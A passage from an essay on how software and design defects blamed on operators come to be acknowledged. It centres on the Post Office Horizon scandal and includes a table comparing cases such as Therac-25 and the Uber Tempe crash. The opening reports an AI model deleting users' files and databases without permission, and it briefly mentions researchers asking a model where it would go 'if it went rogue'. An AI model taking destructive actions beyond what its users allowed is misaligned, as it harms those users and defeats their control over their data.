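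Those ten still have to recognise what they have seen. In July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the model had deleted their files and, in some cases, entire databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies this as harm caused by a malfunctioning AI system, although software wrote the assessment and it does not replace an investigation of each loss. A person whose database has vanished knows that something went wrong and can ask whether it happened to anyone else, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a false discovery may not realise there is anything to report.

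Public access to one model can also help outsiders investigate models they cannot use. Mowshowitz reports that the researchers found the message boards partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for such boards if it went rogue. The researchers could check each suggestion against a public website, though the suggestions themselves proved nothing about OpenAI's internal agents.

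## How the routes combined, how long they took and when they failed

All six routes helped overturn the verdicts in the Post Office Horizon case, but most had failed at least once before they worked. Horizon is the accounting software that British post offices use. For almost 20 years, when Horizon wrongly showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office concluded that the person running the branch had stolen or lost it.

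### How a software fault became a debt

Sub-postmasters run most Post Office branches, often inside their own shops. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system. *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 2021) describes how Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less at the end of a trading period, the sub-postmaster had to make up the difference from savings or future pay. Horizon had no function for disputing its figures, and the branch could not move into the next period until the sub-postmaster had declared the accounts complete.

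Some sub-postmasters who could not pay the shortfall entered false figures to hide it. That is a crime, so a software error could lead an honest person to commit a real offence and plead guilty to it.

Subpostmasters who rang the helpline got little help, because the Post Office treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt. Many later said staff had told them nobody else had the problem. The Post Office expected them to prove that they were not responsible, but Fujitsu held the record of every keystroke. The Post Office could ask for that record but often did not, partly because of the cost. English criminal courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

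Royal Mail's own engineers produced such evidence early on. After several branches reported "phantom sales" that nobody had made, the engineers went to one branch and saw the transactions appear. Fujitsu recorded in April 2001 that the report no longer rested on the sub-postmaster's word alone, but it still put the problem down to operator error. The engineers' observation could have helped other accused sub-postmasters, but those sub-postmasters could not see the Fujitsu file that contained it.

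### What each step added

In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, according to its later article *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer*. Others with similar shortfalls could now see that they were not alone. Later that year sub-postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance to campaign together. Its leader, Alan Bates, was already campaigning, so they might have found one another without the 2009 article, but probably later.

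The article did not stop the prosecutions. In August 2010 a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal defence of Horizon. He warned that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". The same year, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that they had not disclosed to the branches it was affecting, of which there were about 40. Their notes listed the risk that the bug would give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon".

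In July 2012 the Post Office appointed Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to review Horizon. The firm concluded that in some circumstances Horizon could be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. Second Sight depended on the Post Office for documents, and the Post Office ended the firm's work in 2015.

The review had its greatest effect inside the Post Office. In July 2013, a week after Second Sight's interim report, the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office about Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose statements had supported its prosecutions. Jenkins had known of at least two bugs and had not mentioned them. Clarke advised that some people already convicted were entitled to be told. In August he wrote that he had heard that someone had ordered minutes from a meeting about Horizon's faults to be shredded.

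The Post Office's prosecutions based on Horizon data ended that autumn. They would probably have continued longer without the review. But the Post Office did not disclose Clarke's advice until November 2020, so people with convictions spent another seven years without it.

Richard Roll worked in Fujitsu's software support centre from 2001 to 2004. He spoke to the BBC in 2015 and gave the sub-postmasters' lawyers a statement in 2016. He said that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Stephen Parker, a senior Fujitsu employee, called this inaccurate and misleading in a witness statement that he later had to correct. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) gave Roll much of the credit for that correction. There was ample other evidence of bugs, so Roll's testimony mattered most on remote access. Without him, the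 Post Office might have gone on arguing that only someone in the branch could have made a suspicious entry.

#### The error logs and the judgment

About 555 people joined the lawsuit *Bates v Post Office*. Through it they obtained Fujitsu's reports on individual faults and a "known error log" that drew those reports together. As far as the Court of Appeal knew, nobody had disclosed either in any of the 42 prosecutions it reviewed.

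Before the lawsuit, the Post Office had acknowledged two bugs. By the end of the trial its expert accepted 11, and the claimants' expert argued that there were 29. Fraser found 25 that could affect branch accounts, with evidence that 22 of them had had lasting effects. One had affected 88 branches between 2010 and 2015 before anyone discovered it. If the logs had stayed secret, the claimants would have had hundreds of similar stories but much less evidence of the cause.

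The Post Office also argued that software faults accounted for a tiny fraction of the calls to Fujitsu's support centre. Fraser replied that this would be cold comfort to someone with an unexplained shortfall of £25,000. The argument is also statistically flawed, because nobody could tell from Horizon's overall accuracy whether a particular shortfall was a theft. Suppose 12,000 branches each submit 12 statements a year, and bugs falsify one statement in 10,000. Horizon would be right 99.99% of the time but would still create about 14 false shortfalls a year. If thefts caused another 14 of similar size, half of the people under suspicion would be innocent.

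The judgment might never have appeared. In March 2019, during the trial, the Post Office asked Fraser to withdraw from the case. If it had succeeded, the trial would have had to start again under another judge, and the claimants might have run out of money. The parties settled for £57.75 million that December, just before Fraser published his findings. Most of the money went on legal and funding costs. If they had settled a year earlier, the claimants would have had some money but no ruling on Horizon's reliability.

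#### The convictions

A civil judgment does not cancel a criminal conviction, so the Criminal Cases Review Commission used Fraser's findings to send doubtful convictions back to the courts. Southwark Crown Court had already quashed six convictions when the Court of Appeal ruled in April 2021 (New Law Journal, 2021). The Court of Appeal quashed 39 more and dismissed three appeals, according to its later judgment (Court of Appeal, 2021). The prosecutions in those three cases had not depended on Horizon's figures.

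Individual appeals would have taken many more years, and some people never applied. In January 2024 the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* caused a public outcry, and in May Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. Computer Weekly puts the total at more than 700.

### The public inquiry so far

The trial had established what Horizon did, but much less about who had known. A public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, gained the power to compel witnesses in May 2021. Its first volume, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) in July 2025, mainly covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, but the introduction also gives some of his conclusions about the software:

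- Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show gains and losses that were not real.
- A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version could make such errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".
- The 2010 version had similar faults, and employees of both companies knew it.
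- Williams had assumed that the version in use since 2017 was more reliable, but later evidence made him less sure.

Sir Wyn Williams's first report left the question of who was at fault for later (The Independent, *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*). In July 2026 he said he would publish the other five volumes together (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he criticises in volumes 2 and 3, who have a right to respond, but still had to send those for volumes 4 to 6. He expected to need "some months" more.

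The volumes had still not appeared in late November, when Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reported that police had interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects under caution. The police will set out their timetable after assessing the final report. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts Horizon compensation at about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026, for more than 14,000 claimants.

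### How long acknowledgement took

The table compares Horizon with the other main cases. "Time" runs from the first known harm until a maker, regulator, court or official inquiry accepted that the design was at fault. "Further harm" covers harm after the first accident, including any that followed the acknowledgement. Deciding which route was decisive is a judgement, since most cases needed several. In the last six rows, nobody with authority clearly accepted a design defect.

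| Case and first harm | Who got the blame | Decisive route | Who accepted what | Time | Further harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 cargo door, 1972 | Baggage handlers | Independent investigation | NTSB: unsafe latch design | Under 1 month | 346 deaths |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | Pilots | Repeated accidents | Regulators: grounded the fleet over its flight-control software | 5 months | 157 deaths |
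| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Control-room operators | Independent investigation | Presidential commission: poor control-room design, though it still blamed operators | 7 months | None known |
| Therac-25, 1985 | Nobody formally; the maker denied overdoses | Reproduction | FDA: defective machine | 11 months | 5 more overdoses |
| Firestone tyres, by 1996 | Car owners | Journalism | NHTSA: defective tyre design | About 5 years | 88 reported deaths by August 2000, some of them earlier |
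| Toyota throttle, 2007 | Drivers | Court-ordered disclosure | Jury: Toyota liable; the electronic fault remains disputed | 6 years | Disputed |
| Tesla Autopilot in Florida, 2019 | Driver | Court-ordered disclosure | Jury: Tesla 33% responsible; under appeal | 6 years | Not established |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Reactor operators | Independent investigation | International advisers: dangerous reactor design | 6½ years | None known |
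| Boeing 737 rudder, 1991 | Pilots, according to Boeing | Independent investigation | NTSB: probable valve jam | 8 years | 132 deaths |
| GM ignition switch, by 2004 | Drivers | Court-ordered disclosure | GM: recalled the cars | 9 years | 124 deaths in total, by the count of GM's compensation fund |
| Post Office Horizon, 2000 | Sub-postmasters | Court-ordered disclosure | High Court: bugs caused false shortfalls | Almost 20 years | About 1,000 wrongful prosecutions |
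| Comet take-offs, 1952 | Captain | Repeated accidents | Maker changed the wing; the verdict stood | – | 11 deaths |
| Mount Erebus, 1979 | Captain | Independent investigation | Royal commission: the airline's error, not the aircraft | – | None known |
| Remington 700 rifle, by the early 1980s | People handling the rifle | Court-ordered disclosure | Maker offered new triggers but denied a defect | – | At least two dozen deaths blamed on the trigger; published counts differ widely |
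| USS *Iowa*, 1989 | A sailor | Reproduction | Navy withdrew the accusation only | – | None known |
| Mull of Kintyre Chinook, 1994 | Pilots | Independent review | Defence ministry withdrew the finding only | – | None known |
| F-22 oxygen supply, 2010 | Pilot | Insiders | Air Force kept its finding | – | Not established |

In 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open at another plant, and operators there also cut off the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that made both plants' reactors urged it to send out clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

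The first international report on Chernobyl, in 1986, relied on the Soviet account and stressed the operators' rule violations. A revised report in 1992 gave more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. The revised report still criticised the operators, but it found that some of their supposed violations had not broken any rule.

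NASA engineers who examined Toyota's electronic throttle for the US regulator in 2011 found no electronic cause for the dangerous accelerations, but said this did not prove one was impossible. In 2013 experts who had studied the source code persuaded an Oklahoma jury that the software could have caused a fatal crash six years earlier. Toyota disputed this and settled before the jury could add punitive damages. It had separately recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals.

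Across the 11 cases with an accepted defect, the median time to acknowledgement was about six years, or about five without the disputed Toyota and Tesla verdicts. The four fastest cases all involved a dramatic failure, after which either a major inquiry began at once or, with the Therac-25, a hospital physicist reproduced the failure. In most of the slower cases, the defect harmed one or a few people at a time, in separate places, and each person had to argue with the maker alone.

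Finding a defect quickly didn't always prevent further harm. The NTSB identified the DC-10's faulty latch design within weeks, but it could only recommend a change, and the FAA chose not to order one.

### How long an AI model stays in service

OpenAI offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 21 months, from May 2024 to February 2026. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, after about a year. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in 2025, after less than five months. Updates can replace a single version of a model even sooner.

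Only four of the 11 defects were acknowledged within 21 months, which is how long GPT-4o was available. The Raine lawsuit is already following the slower pattern, as it has outlasted the model. GPT-4o's sycophancy is an exception, because OpenAI acknowledged it within days.

Acknowledging a defect after a model has been retired can still clear the person who was blamed, and may lead the developer to change how it trains the next model, but only if the evidence survives. In 2019 Fraser could rule on the original version of Horizon, which the Post Office had replaced nine years earlier, largely because Fujitsu's fault records still existed.

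### Who uncovers corporate fraud

There is a count of who uncovers corporate fraud, but no comparable count for design defects. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media for 13% and industry regulators for 13%. Auditors, whose job is to check the accounts, accounted for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, for 7%.

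Money seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Under a US law, whistleblowers can receive a share of what the government recovers from companies that defraud it. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

These figures support trying several routes, because no single group found most of the frauds. They are a weaker guide to which route will expose a defect, because at least one person inside the company knows about a fraud, whereas a defect can exist without anyone noticing. Insiders were not the decisive route in any of the table's 11 accepted defects, although 11 cases are too few to prove much. The study also credits each fraud to one main source, which would be hard to do for Horizon because the journalists, the insider and the court each supplied something different.

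### The verdicts that nobody overturned

The table leaves out wrong verdicts that nobody has discovered, so it makes the routes look more effective, and acknowledgement look faster, than they really are. For example, a defect from 2015 that takes 20 years to emerge can't appear in the table until 2035. The table also doesn't show how often blaming the operator is correct, as it largely was with the Audi 5000.

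Some hidden cases may come to light only because of a famous one. Between 1992 and 2000, before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that it was only in 2024 that a review by the consultancy Kroll found Capture was also likely to have been faulty. Probably nobody would have commissioned that review if the Horizon campaign had failed. In October 2026 the government announced an investigation into other software that post offices used before Horizon.

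Dyck, Morse and Zingales later studied how much fraud stays hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. More of their frauds came to light than at other companies, and the researchers used that difference to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. Nobody has run an equivalent test on operator-error verdicts, and the proportion of mistaken verdicts that come to light could be quite different.

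#### The Uber crash in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash of March 2018 shows that a verdict against an operator can stand even when investigators publish strong evidence about the system. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber's engineers had also programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding, to prevent unnecessary braking. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking system during automated driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

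In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The only person convicted was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The operator was looking at her phone, so she was not blameless, but a jury never weighed her conduct against Uber's decisions. The NTSB had named her inattention as the probable cause, though its findings did not bind prosecutors. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so there was no trial in which their lawyers could question the company's engineers under oath.

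### The order in which to try the routes

Anyone facing a criminal charge should see a lawyer before doing anything else and demand the machine's records before entering a plea. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty without knowing that Fujitsu kept error logs. A lawyer can also say how long the person has to sue. After that, it makes sense to start with what is cheap or likely to disappear, and leave the slow and expensive routes for later:

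1. Save the evidence. Write down what happened, copy the conversation or screen, and ask the company in writing to keep its logs and the exact version of the product. When Horizon failed to record a £150 withdrawal during an outage in 2016, a woman working at the branch, Mrs Burke, traced the customer and got proof from his bank. The Post Office corrected her account within days. Fraser concluded that it had wanted more than her word.
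2. Look for other people with the same problem. This costs little, and even one close match from a stranger weakens the claim that the user was careless. Record the details of the failure before reading other people's accounts, so that their stories do not influence the description.
3. Try to reproduce the failure, preferably with an expert and before the company changes the product. Count the unsuccessful attempts too.
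4. Take the evidence to a regulator or an independent investigator. They can demand records without charging the person who complains, and several matching cases give them a better reason to act than one. If an official investigation is already under way, this step should come first, because its early findings can be hard to change.
5. Approach journalists or outside researchers if the authorities do nothing. Document the original cases first, because publicity also attracts mistaken ones.
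6. Look for people who have worked on the product. They are hard to find before a case becomes public, and Roll spoke to the BBC six years after the first Computer Weekly article. They can explain which records exist and what the company calls them.
7. Sue for the internal records. This is usually the slowest and most expensive route, and it works best when the lawyers already know what to ask for. It was also decisive in the Horizon and GM cases, where the company held evidence that nobody else could obtain. Before accepting a settlement, the claimant should ask whether its terms would stop other people from using that evidence.
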